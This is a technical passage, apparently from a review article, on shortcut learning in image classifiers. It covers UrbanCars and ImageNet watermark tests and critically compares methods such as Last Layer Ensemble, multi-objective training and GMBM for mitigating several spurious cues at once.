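The published figures can also be used to check how much of the widening reflects heavier reliance on a cue. A cue's effect is the accuracy lost when that cue changes from matching to misleading while the other stays the same. The gaps measure this effect only on images where the other cue matches. The following results, in points of accuracy, average the effect over images where the other cue matches and images where it misleads.

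| Method | Background's effect, with object labels | Object's effect, with background labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 37 | 33 |
| Subsampling | 64 | 38 |
| Group DRO | 44 | 40 |
| Domain-independent | 38 | 28 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 39 | 32 |

Subsampling with object labels still shows strong amplification, and group DRO shows a moderate amount for either cue. The averages show no amplification for domain-independent training. Its object gap more than doubled, but the object's average effect fell, as in the middle row of the voting example. Neither measure gives the weights directly, because accuracy can't rise above 100% however large the total is. Even so, if amplification means a heavier weight, these data don't fully support the finding that all four methods amplify the unlabelled shortcut. The finding does hold as a statement about particular groups of images.

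When given labels for both cues, every method brought all three gaps closer to zero. Domain-independent training did best, with accuracy between 86.8% and 89.4% whichever cues were misleading. Its in-distribution accuracy was 8.6 points below that of standard training. Some loss is unavoidable, because a network that ignores both cues can't use them in the 90% of cases where both are right. Subsampling lost much more, 26.5 points, because it left only 80 images for training.

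Li and colleagues used the same balanced subset for subsampling and deep feature reweighting, so the methods differ only in that subsampling trains the whole network and deep feature reweighting retrains just the last layer. Deep feature reweighting improved the joint gap much less when both cues were labelled (−45.2, against −6.3 for subsampling), but it also worsened the background gap much less when only the object was labelled (−19.1, against −60.2 for subsampling). Li and colleagues call it the more conservative choice when some shortcuts may be unlabelled.

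### Two cues learned at different times

Methods that guess the shortcut labels don't need a list of cues, but they may not avoid the problem. JTT and EIIL base their guesses on a reference network at an early stage of standard training, so the result depends on what that network has learned by then. Li and colleagues tracked this on the balanced validation set by comparing the network's "urban" or "country" predictions with the labels of the car, the background and the object. On this set, the predictions of a network that ignored the background would match the background label half the time.

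The network learned the background first and the object later. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), its predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of images and with the object in 60.6%. After the second epoch, both figures were about 71%.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
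| JTT, reference after 1 epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, reference after 2 epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, reference after 1 epoch | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, reference after 2 epochs | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| LfF | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| DebiAN | 98.0 | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

A reference network trained for one epoch makes most of its mistakes on images with misleading backgrounds. JTT repeats the misclassified images 100 times in the second round of training, so the background no longer predicts the class, but the object still largely does. EIIL's environments lead to a similar correction. Both methods therefore narrow the background gap and widen the object gap.

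After two epochs, the mistakes also include many images with a misleading object, and the effect reverses. The explanation is less complete here because the reference network's predictions matched the two cues about equally often, which might suggest a balanced correction. The training curves alone don't explain why most of the correction applied to the object.

Training JTT's reference networks for longer, at 40 to 60 epochs (a range used on Waterbirds), left gaps almost the same as those of standard training. Adding a second companion network to LfF, so that each might pick up a different shortcut, also barely changed the gaps. DebiAN did not amplify any shortcut, but it did little to remove them.

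CutMix is a common form of data augmentation that isn't designed to counter shortcuts. It pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. Li and colleagues suggest that this rewards the network for attending to whatever covers the most area, which is usually the background. With CutMix, the background gap tripled to −45.0 while the object gap shrank. CutMix had a similar effect on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy fell from 73.9% to 47.4%.

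Not all the general-purpose techniques amplified a shortcut. Spectral decoupling narrowed the object gap to −3.6 and the joint gap to −36.1, and barely changed the background gap. Some of the changes the paper counts as amplification are also too small to mean much. For example, Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, moved the background gap from −15.3 to −15.8.

### The carton watermark in ImageNet

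UrbanCars is an artificial dataset with correlations of a chosen strength. Li and colleagues also examined ImageNet to find out whether several shortcuts coexist in ordinary training data. Many of its training images for the class "carton" have a one-line watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory or of a contact person there. None of the carton images in the validation set has such a watermark. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, although its accuracy over all classes was 76%.

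The researchers built a new test set, ImageNet-W, by placing a translucent watermark over the centre of every validation image. It repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. They defined two measures:

- The *watermark gap* is accuracy on the watermarked images minus accuracy on the originals, over all 1,000 classes.
- The *carton gap* is the rise in accuracy on real cartons after the watermark appears. A positive value indicates that the network treats the watermark as evidence for a carton.

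ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The average probability it gave to "carton" over images of every class rose from 0.07% to 7.6%, and it misclassified images of goldfish and ostriches as cartons.

The two measures work best together because a watermark also covers part of the picture, so some of the overall loss may have nothing to do with cartons. Comparing different watermark texts helps to separate the effects. The English word "shortcut" lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.4 points but raised carton accuracy by only 8, while a Korean text lowered accuracy by 12.3 points and raised carton accuracy by 34. The shortcut tends to be stronger when the watermark looks more like the dense Chinese characters in the training images. The carton gap is a coarse measure because the validation set has only 50 cartons, so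 each one counts for 2 points.

### Measures for texture and background

ImageNet has no shortcut labels, so the other two cues also need separate test sets. *Stylized ImageNet* repaints each photograph in the style of a painting, which preserves the outlines of objects but replaces their texture. *ImageNet-R* contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. For both, the gap is accuracy on these images minus accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

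*ImageNet-9* tests how much models rely on the background when sorting images into nine broad classes. One version places each object on a background from another image of its own class, and a second uses a background from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second, called the gap, measures this reliance. Both versions contain the same cut-and-paste flaws, so their effects should largely cancel out.

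Li and colleagues used these measures to test targeted augmentation on ResNet-50, retraining only its last layer. Adding stylised copies of the training images narrowed the Stylized ImageNet gap from −69.4 to −64.0 but widened the carton gap from +30 to +36. Replacing backgrounds narrowed the ImageNet-9 gap from −5.2 to −4.7 but also widened the carton gap to +36. Adding random watermarks narrowed the watermark gap from −25.4 to −5.8 and widened the ImageNet-9 gap slightly, from −5.2 to −5.3.

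An increase from +30 to +36 amounts to three cartons, which is weak evidence by itself. But an increase is plausible, because style transfer keeps the outlines of the characters and sometimes makes them stand out more, and a new background leaves a watermark on the object untouched. A ResNet-50 trained from start to finish on stylised images alone gives clearer evidence. Its carton gap was +52, compared with +40 after standard training, and its background gap was −7.8, compared with −5.5.

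### Vision transformers on the ImageNet tests

The 2023 paper uses ResNet-50 for all of its UrbanCars results and for its main comparison of mitigation methods on ImageNet. Its evidence on transformers comes mostly from testing existing models, which differ in how they were pretrained, not in which shortcut someone tried to remove.

The table compares standard training with three kinds of pretraining. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image. SWAG learns to predict the hashtags of 3.6 billion Instagram images. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and it can classify ImageNet photographs without further training by comparing them with the class names. In the vision transformer (ViT) names, B and L mean base and large, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

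| Model and training | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-R gap | ImageNet-9 gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | −26.6 | +40 | −69.0 | −56.0 | −5.5 |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 81.1 | −6.7 | +26 | −62.6 | −50.4 | −5.4 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE, fine-tuned | 83.7 | −4.6 | +24 | −65.2 | −47.1 | −4.5 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG, last layer trained | 81.9 | −7.8 | +18 | −67.3 | −19.8 | −10.4 |
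| ViT-L/16, standard | 79.7 | −6.1 | +34 | −61.4 | −53.2 | −6.5 |
| ViT-L/16, MAE, fine-tuned | 86.0 | −4.4 | +22 | −62.5 | −36.5 | −3.5 |
| ViT-L/16, SWAG, fine-tuned | 88.1 | −3.2 | +20 | −63.5 | −12.3 | −2.9 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP, no fine-tuning | 76.6 | −4.5 | +12 | −61.3 | −6.3 | −3.7 |

The watermark reduced the transformers' accuracy far less than ResNet-50's, but they still relied on the shortcut. Adding the watermark raised the carton accuracy of a large vision transformer with standard training by 34 points. CLIP had a carton gap of +12, even though it was never trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, which is that LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, also contains watermarked photographs of cartons.

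A ViT-B/16 pretrained with SWAG shows the clearest contrast between two shortcuts. When only its last layer was trained on ImageNet, its ImageNet-R gap was 30 points narrower than with standard training, but its background gap was almost twice as wide. Fine-tuning the whole network narrowed the background gap to −4.4, better than with standard training, so SWAG pretraining does not always lead to heavy reliance on the background.

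The texture results are weaker evidence. Li and colleagues count MAE as amplifying the texture shortcut because its Stylized ImageNet gap is wider than that of standard training. For ViT-L/16, accuracy on stylised images rose from 18.2% to 23.5%, and the gap widened by one point because accuracy on ordinary photographs rose more. But when only the last layer of SWAG was trained, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on stylised images did fall, from 18.5% to 14.6%. At the large size, CLIP did better than standard training on every cue, though its ImageNet accuracy was about three points lower.

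One test on a transformer did involve a method aimed at a particular shortcut, RobustViT, which uses object masks to steer a ViT-B/16 away from the background. It narrowed the ImageNet-9 gap from −5.4 to −5.0, but the watermark gap widened from −6.7 to −7.4 and accuracy on stylised images fell by about two points. These changes are consistent with amplification, but small. The 2023 paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, narrowed every gap when added to MAE.

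### Re-runs on newer models

Three studies from 2026 used UrbanCars to test transformers. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) fine-tuned ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and averaged their results. Worst-group accuracy was 47.7% with standard training, 65.0% with JTT and 68.9% with group DRO. The two-cue problem thus remained difficult, but worst-group accuracy doesn't measure whether a method amplified a shortcut, and the averages don't separate the transformer's results from the ResNet's.

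A separate experiment by Wang and Lu does isolate the transformer. They replaced the internal vectors at a cue's location with vectors from the same image without the cue, one layer at a time. In early layers, this undid the cue's influence on the prediction. In 89% of the image-and-cue pairs that passed their checks, the replacement stopped working at some depth, typically about 62% of the way through ViT-B/16.

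Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of a CLIP ViT-L/14. The classifier got 81.2% of the balanced test images right. Accuracy in the worst group was 68.6% where only the background was misleading, 65.3% where only the object was, and 38.7% where both were. As with ResNet-50, two misleading cues lowered accuracy much more than one did. Part of the explanation is that changing an image's background altered the features almost as much as changing the type of car did.

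Mertia and colleagues then applied PRISM, which uses a language model to predict the misleading cues from the class names and removes the corresponding directions from the features. Accuracy when both cues were misleading fell to 3.2%. Replacing the predictions with correct descriptions of the two cues raised it to 17.7%, still well below the result with no correction. They attribute the drop to overlap between the directions for background and object, so that removing one leaves a residue that the classifier can still use, and they call this a Whac-A-Mole failure. But accuracy fell for both cues, and overall accuracy dropped to 67.9% even with the correct descriptions. These drops fit equally well with their other suggestion, that the correction also removed information about the car.

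The broadest re-run is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, in which Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that link images and text. Most of them use vision transformers, and none was trained on UrbanCars. The models chose between descriptions such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a pickup car". Across all 194, worst-group accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the number of parameters (0.05), but a rank correlation of 0.41 with the amount of training data.

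Model size correlated more strongly with accuracy on images where both cues match (0.52) than on images where both mislead (0.16), which suggests that larger models were better at using context as well as at recognising cars. In 26 comparisons where the models differed only in size, the larger one scored 4.2 points lower in the worst group on average, although it scored higher in some comparisons. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet reached 86.4% and 31.2% in the worst UrbanCars group.

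Some of that spread may have a simpler cause than shortcuts. A model that recognizes too narrow a range of sedans would label many urban cars as country cars regardless of their surroundings, which would also lower its worst-group accuracy. Separate accuracy gaps for the background and the object would distinguish the two explanations, but Sarridis and colleagues report only each model's worst-group accuracy.

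## Training against several named shortcuts, 2023 to 2025

In the 2023 tests on UrbanCars, all four label-based methods narrowed every gap when they had shortcut labels for both cues. One response to the Whac-A-Mole dilemma is therefore to name every known shortcut and train against all of them together. Three methods from 2023 to 2025 do this. Last Layer Ensemble needs a way to alter each cue in an image, but no record of which images contain which cues. Multi-objective training and GMBM need a shortcut label for every cue in every training image.

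### One last layer per augmentation

Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble in the same paper that described the dilemma. The user first chooses an augmentation for each named shortcut that alters its cue. On ImageNet, style transfer changes the texture, a second augmentation moves the object to a background from another class, and a third adds random Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters at a random position and size.

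Training one classifier on all these images works less well because the augmentations conflict. Style transfer and background changes leave the watermark on carton images, and style transfer sometimes makes it more visible. A classifier trained on such images can therefore stop relying on texture or background and rely more on the watermark.

Last Layer Ensemble keeps the augmentations apart in the last stage of the network:

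1. A shared feature extractor turns every image, original or augmented, into a feature vector.
2. Each kind of image trains its own classification layer on these features. K shortcuts require K + 1 layers, because the original images also have one.
3. A further layer, the shift classifier, learns to predict which augmentation an image has undergone. It needs no human labels, because the training program knows which augmentation it applied.
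4. At test time, every classification layer scores the image, and the shift classifier's probabilities weight the scores.

The final scores are Σ_d P(d | x) z_d(x), where z_d(x) are the scores from layer d and P(d | x) is the probability that image x has undergone augmentation d.

In an invented example, a watermark covers a photograph of a goldfish. The layers trained on original images, stylised images and new backgrounds score "carton" above "goldfish" by 3, 4 and 3 points, while the layer trained on watermarks scores "goldfish" higher by 2 points. A plain average puts "carton" ahead by 2 points. If the shift classifier gives the watermark layer a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, "goldfish" is ahead by 1.2 points.

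Li and colleagues tested this weighting on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 whose feature extractor stayed frozen.

| Version | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-9 gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| One layer for all augmentations | −6.7 | +18 | −66.8 | −5.1 |
| Separate layers, plain average | −17.8 | +36 | −66.5 | −4.8 |
| Separate layers, shift classifier | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

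Without the shift classifier, the carton gap rose from +10 to +36, which is wider than after standard training. Splitting the last layer therefore helps little by itself, and on watermarks it did worse than a single layer trained on everything. Most of the benefit depends on recognising how an image has been altered. This is easier when the test images resemble the training augmentations, as in Stylized ImageNet, which uses the same style-transfer procedure. The gain was only 1.3 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and sculptures that none of the augmentations imitate. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

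### Why the shift classifier must not train the features

On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues trained the whole ResNet-50. They used masks to cut out the car and the object, then filled the holes with pieces of the surrounding background. The background augmentation places a car and its object on the background of an image of the other type of car. The object augmentation replaces the object with one from an image of the other type of car.

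These swaps use the car labels but no shortcut labels. Because 95% of country cars have a country background, an urban car receives a misleading background about 95% of the time. The object beside it is still misleading in about 5% of cases, so both cues mislead in roughly 4.75% of the background-augmented images, 19 times the share of such images in the original training set.

To recognise such a swap, the shift classifier needs features that describe the background and the object. If its training signal reached the feature extractor, it would reward the extractor for encoding the very cues that the method is meant to suppress. Li and colleagues therefore stop the gradient at the shift classifier, so that its errors update only its own weights. Their tests with ResNet-50 show how much this matters:

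| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble, gradient not stopped | 97.3 | −3.3 | −2.6 | −7.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble, frozen features | 97.3 | −11.2 | −9.0 | −43.3 |
| Domain-independent, labels for both cues | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

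Stopping the gradient changed each gap by less than two points. Freezing the features had a far larger effect, which suggests that most of the improvement on UrbanCars comes from retraining the feature extractor on augmented images.

Domain-independent training has the smaller joint gap, but Last Layer Ensemble is more accurate in every group. Where both cues mislead, Last Layer Ensemble classifies 90.8% of images correctly, compared with 89.4% for domain-independent training. It doesn't use shortcut labels in training, but it does rely on masks that show exactly where the car and the object are. Li and colleagues also used the labels of both cues on the validation set to decide when to stop training.

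### Last Layer Ensemble on vision transformers

Li and colleagues also applied the method to vision transformers on ImageNet, again training only the last layers. Three of the models had been pretrained as masked autoencoders (MAE) and one on Instagram hashtags (SWAG).

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-9 gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
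| ViT-B/16, MAE | 83.7 | −4.6 | +24 | −65.2 | −4.5 |
| With Last Layer Ensemble | 83.7 | −2.5 | +6 | −58.8 | −3.7 |
| ViT-L/16, MAE | 86.0 | −4.4 | +22 | −62.5 | −3.5 |
| With Last Layer Ensemble | 85.8 | −1.7 | +12 | −56.3 | −2.8 |
| ViT-H/14 (huge), MAE | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 | −62.3 | −3.2 |
| With Last Layer Ensemble | 86.8 | −1.1 | +28 | −55.7 | −2.4 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG | 85.3 | −5.4 | +24 | −67.0 | −4.4 |
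| With Last Layer Ensemble | 85.4 | −2.5 | +8 | −60.9 | −3.2 |

Every gap narrowed in all four models, and ordinary accuracy barely fell. These are the only transformer results for any of the three methods, and they show no amplification among the named shortcuts. But much of the models' reliance on the shortcuts remained. The largest model's carton gap shrank by only two points, equivalent to one photograph. ViT-B/16 with MAE pretraining classified only 24.9% of stylised images correctly, up from 18.5%.

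### Groups as competing objectives

In *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) adjusted how much each group of images counts in training and left the images unchanged. Their method groups images by whether each cue matches or misleads, so it needs a shortcut label for every cue. A cue *matches* if its value is the most common one for the image's class, and otherwise it *misleads*. Two cues give four groups: both match, only the first misleads, only the second misleads, and both mislead.

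Each of these four groups contains images of every class, unlike the groups in group DRO, so a model has to perform the full classification task in each one. At least when there are two classes, a rule based on the first cue is always right in the two groups where that cue matches the class and always wrong in the other two. A model can do well in all four groups only by relying on the core feature.

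Let Lₙ(θ) be the average loss on group n, and let the weights wₙ be positive numbers that sum to 1. The network minimises

Σₙ wₙ Lₙ(θ)

The weights come from adjustable numbers αₙ through a softmax, wₙ = exp(αₙ) / Σₘ exp(αₘ). Every few training steps (ten on the main dataset), the method also adjusts the αₙ by gradient descent on a second objective:

Σₙ wₙ Lₙ + λ ‖Σₙ wₙ ∇Lₙ‖²

The last term, the squared length of the combined gradient, comes from MGDA, an earlier algorithm for optimising several objectives at once. If the combined gradient is zero, the network is at a *Pareto-stationary* point, where no small step lowers every group's loss to first order. The factor λ starts at zero and grows at each adjustment by an amount proportional to that squared length, so the gradient term gets more weight as training proceeds.

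An invented network with two parameters and two groups shows why a short combined gradient is useful. The first parameter sets how much the network uses the core feature, and the second sets how much it uses the shortcut. In the group where the shortcut matches the label, increasing either parameter lowers the loss, and the gradient is (−1, −2). In the group where the shortcut is misleading, increasing the second parameter raises the loss, and the gradient is (−1, +1).

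| Weight, cue matches | Weight, cue misleads | Combined gradient | Squared length |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | (−1, −1.85) | 4.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | (−1, −0.50) | 1.25 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | (−1, 0) | 1.00 |

Gradient descent moves each parameter against its gradient. The weights in the first row correspond to standard training on data where the cue matches 95% of the time. With these weights, reliance on the shortcut grows almost twice as fast as use of the core feature. Equal weights still increase reliance on the shortcut slightly. In the last row, the two groups' contributions to the shortcut parameter's gradient cancel out, so the step changes only the core parameter. That row also has the shortest combined gradient.

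Differentiating the second objective gives the weight update, with learning rate η:

αₖ ← αₖ − η wₖ [(Lₖ − L̄) + 2λ(g · ∇Lₖ − ‖g‖²)]

Here g is the combined gradient and L̄ is the weighted average loss. In the row with equal weights, g · ∇Lₖ − ‖g‖² is +0.75 for the group where the cue matches and −0.75 for the group where it misleads. If ηλ = 0.1 and the two losses are equal, one update raises the misleading group's weight from 0.50 to about 0.54.

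The other part of the update, Lₖ − L̄, gives more weight to groups with a below-average loss, the opposite of what group DRO does. Kim and colleagues argue that a very low training loss can be a sign that the network has memorised a group's images and will fail on new ones. Training draws equally from every group, and in their main dataset the rarest group has 150 images while the largest has 60,802. Each image from the rarest group therefore recurs about 400 times as often as one from the largest, and the network soon memorises it.

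Their ablation gives this argument little support. With fixed equal weights, ResNet-18 reached an average accuracy of 79.2% over the four groups. Adjusting the weights by the loss part alone lowered this to 77.3%, while the gradient part alone raised it to 82.3%. The two together reached 82.9%, so nearly all of the gain seems to come from reducing the conflict between gradients. An earlier workshop paper, *Removing Multiple Biases through the Lens of Multi-task Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2023), had already described the loss part alone as working against the goal.

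### MultiCelebA and the other tests

That ablation used MultiCelebA, which Kim and colleagues built from the face photographs in CelebA. The task is to recognise high cheekbones, and the cues are gender and age. In the training set, most people with high cheekbones are young women and most of the others are older men. Each cue fits this pattern in 95.3% of the images, and neither does in 0.22%. Unlike UrbanCars, MultiCelebA consists of unedited photographs.

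The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18. The 2023 comparison didn't include LISA, which trains on blends of two images that have either the same class or the same cue values.

| Method | Both match | Only age misleads | Only gender misleads | Both mislead | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 | 66.2 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 91.3 | 83.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 62.5 |
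| LfF | 79.8 | 71.7 | 80.2 | 71.5 | 75.8 |
| Subsampling | 77.1 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| Group DRO | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| Group upweighting | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| LISA | 82.8 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Multi-objective training | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.9 |

The average for standard training is recalculated from its four group scores, because the published value of 63.8 doesn't match them. The published value appears to be left over from the workshop paper, where standard training scored 30.3% on images with two misleading cues.

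Multi-objective training did best where both cues mislead, beating simple upweighting by four points. That lead is fairly small, given three runs per method and a standard deviation of 3.6 points for upweighting. Group DRO did worse than upweighting, which is consistent with the memorisation argument. All the methods that handled the hardest group well lost at least 15 points where both cues match the label, so much of the 98.2% accuracy that standard training reached there must have come from gender and age.

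Kim and colleagues also tested the same networks with further cues whose labels they had not supplied in training. When a third cue, a slightly open mouth, misled along with the first two, multi-objective training scored 70.0%, subsampling 65.8%, upweighting 63.4% and standard training 11.1%. They present this as evidence that multi-objective training extends beyond two shortcuts, but it already had most of its lead over standard training with two. Adding the misleading mouth cue lowered the scores of multi-objective training by 12.6 points and subsampling by 12.2, so neither offered much protection against it. Adding a fourth cue, smiling, reduced multi-objective training to 43.1% and group DRO to 29.6%.

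On UrbanCars with ResNet-50, multi-objective training classified 87.6% of images correctly when both cues misled, compared with 80.8% for LISA and 80.0% for upweighting. Its in-distribution accuracy was 91.8%. The comparison omits domain-independent training, which had reached 89.4% on the same group with the same labels, and Last Layer Ensemble, which had reached 90.8%. It also gives no separate results for images where only one cue misleads, so readers can't tell whether the method treats the two shortcuts equally.

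The correlations are stronger in Multi-Color MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with one background colour on the left and another on the right. The left colour matches the digit in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%. With a small fully connected network, multi-objective training reached an average accuracy of 80.0% over the four groups and group DRO 78.7%, a difference within the variation between runs. On images where neither colour matched the digit, group DRO scored higher, at 52.3% against 48.1%. Kim and colleagues chose the settings for this dataset using the test images, so these small differences are even less informative.

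The same test produced one of the most extreme cases of amplification on record. LfF raised accuracy from 79.5% to 98.6% on digits where only the left colour misleads, but lowered it from 96.5% to 4.7% on digits where only the right colour does.

### GMBM: expose the shortcuts, then suppress them

*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) presents Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), which first gives the classifier explicit access to the named cues and then penalises their influence. GMBM requires a label for every cue in every training image.

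In the first stage, each cue has its own encoder, a network that learns to predict that cue from the image. Let h be the feature vector from the main network and bⱼ the vector from encoder j. The method compares their directions by the cosine of the angle between them and turns the results into weights that sum to 1:

aⱼ = exp(cos(h, bⱼ)) / Σₘ exp(cos(h, bₘ))

The classifier then predicts the class from the mixture h′ = h + Σⱼ aⱼ bⱼ. With cosines of 0.6 for one cue and 0.1 for another, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, so the cue more similar to the main features contributes more. Dwivedi and colleagues argue that the classifier learns to discount cues that it receives explicitly. Another plausible reason, which also motivates product of experts, is that the main network gains less by learning the cues itself because the encoders already supply them.

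The second stage freezes the encoders and trains the main network and classifier on h alone. For each cue, it takes the part of bⱼ that is perpendicular to h:

lⱼ = bⱼ − (h · bⱼ / ‖h‖²) h

The training loss is the usual classification loss L plus 0.01 × Σⱼ (∇ₕL · lⱼ)². The product ∇ₕL · lⱼ measures how fast the loss changes when the features move slightly in direction lⱼ. For example, if h = (3, 0) and bⱼ = (1, 2), then lⱼ = (0, 2). If the gradient is (−0.5, 0.4), the product is 0.8 and its square is 0.64. Here the penalty pushes the second component of the gradient towards zero and does not depend on the first. The encoders are no longer needed after training.

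Dwivedi and colleagues overstate the result by calling it "provable invariance" to the named cues. A small penalty discourages sensitivity to slight changes in the features of the training images, but does not guarantee invariance when a cue changes completely. It also does not apply to any part of bⱼ that points in the same direction as h, so if the main features already consist largely of the cue, both lⱼ and the penalty are close to zero.

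The experiments used a seven-layer convolutional network on digits with coloured foregrounds and backgrounds, and ResNet-18 on photographs from CelebA and COCO. Both photograph tests involved predicting gender, with lipstick and heavy make-up as the cues in CelebA and sports or kitchen objects as the cues in COCO. The digit rows give accuracy on a test set where colour and digit are uncorrelated, and the other rows give accuracy on images where the cue is misleading. BAdd was the strongest earlier method in most of the comparisons.

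| Test | Standard training | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits, colours match in 90% of training images | 82.5 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| Digits, 95% | 57.9 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| Digits, 99% | 25.5 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| CelebA, lipstick | 89.1 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| CelebA, heavy make-up | 84.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| COCO, sports objects | 64.61 | 77.81 | 83.85 |
| COCO, kitchen objects | 67.36 | 83.05 | 83.35 |

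GMBM improved on standard training for both cues in each photograph dataset, so these figures show no sign of amplification. Its lead over BAdd is clear for strongly coloured digits and sports objects, but doubtful for kitchen objects, because the paper's text gives GMBM's accuracy as 82.35%, which would put it below BAdd. The accuracy tables report neither variation between runs nor separate results for the photographs in which both cues mislead.

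### Scaled Bias Amplification

Dwivedi and colleagues also proposed a measure of how far a model exaggerates the link between a cue and a class. An older measure, Multi-Attribute Bias Amplification, compares the model's test predictions with the correlations in the training data. This comparison penalises a good model when the test set lacks those correlations. On the most strongly coloured digits, standard training scored 14.5 and GMBM scored 26.7, where higher is worse, although GMBM was almost three times as accurate.

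*Scaled Bias Amplification* (SBA) uses only the test set:

SBA = (1 / (|G| |M|)) Σ_g Σ_m |p̂(g | m) − p(g | m)| / √(N_m + ε)

Among the N_m test images with cue value m, p(g | m) is the share that belong to class g, and p̂(g | m) is the share that the model assigns to class g. |G| and |M| are the numbers of classes and cue values, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better. Dividing by the square root gives rare cue values more weight, but less than dividing by N_m itself would.

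Suppose 20 of 400 people wearing lipstick are men and the model labels only 8 of the 400 as men. The true share of men is 5% and the predicted share is 2%. The difference of 3 percentage points, divided by √400 = 20, contributes 0.15. The published scores presumably also use percentages, since several are above 1, which the formula can't produce with fractions.

| Method | Digits, 90% | Digits, 95% | Digits, 99% | CelebA | COCO |
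|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| BAdd | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| GMBM | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The scores don't always match accuracy. BAdd and GMBM have the same score on the most strongly coloured digits, even though GMBM is five points more accurate. On CelebA, GMBM scores almost the same as standard training. BAdd scores far worse, even though it is more accurate than standard training on images where either cue misleads. Dwivedi and colleagues take GMBM's score of 0.35 as a sign that gender and make-up remain partly entangled.

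SBA itself may explain part of the disagreement, because opposite errors cancel out. If the model mistakes 15 of the 20 men with lipstick for women and 15 of the 380 women for men, it still labels 20 people as men, so the contribution to SBA is zero even though three quarters of the men are misclassified. Because SBA uses an absolute value, it also scores a weakened correlation in the predictions no better than an exaggerated one. SBA is therefore useful alongside accuracy on images with misleading cues, but does not adequately replace it.

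### The cost of adding another shortcut

Each new shortcut requires Last Layer Ensemble to add one classification layer, one output to the shift classifier and another set of augmented images. This takes modest computation, but someone must design an augmentation that alters the new cue. Li and colleagues did this for colour and texture by training a further layer on edge drawings of the ImageNet photographs. On ViT-B/16 with MAE pretraining, the gap between photographs and sketches narrowed from −46.7 to −43.2, and the other gaps hardly changed. On ViT-L/16, the carton gap widened from +12 to +16. This increase amounts to only two photographs, but it may have arisen because edge drawings also preserve the outline of a watermark.

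In multi-objective training, each added two-valued cue doubles the number of groups, and each weight update needs a separate gradient for every group. These updates are infrequent, so total training time at first grows more slowly than the number of groups. Kim and colleagues measured 67 seconds per pass through MultiCelebA for two shortcuts, 82 for three and 113 for four. With many more shortcuts, computing the group gradients would take up most of the training time.

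As cues are added, a dataset soon runs out of images in which all of them mislead. If four independent cues each matched the label in 95% of MultiCelebA's roughly 67,000 training images, the expected number of images in which all four mislead would be less than one. Even with CelebA's 40 attributes to choose from, Kim and colleagues struggled to find more than five suitable cues, and some groups became empty as they added more.

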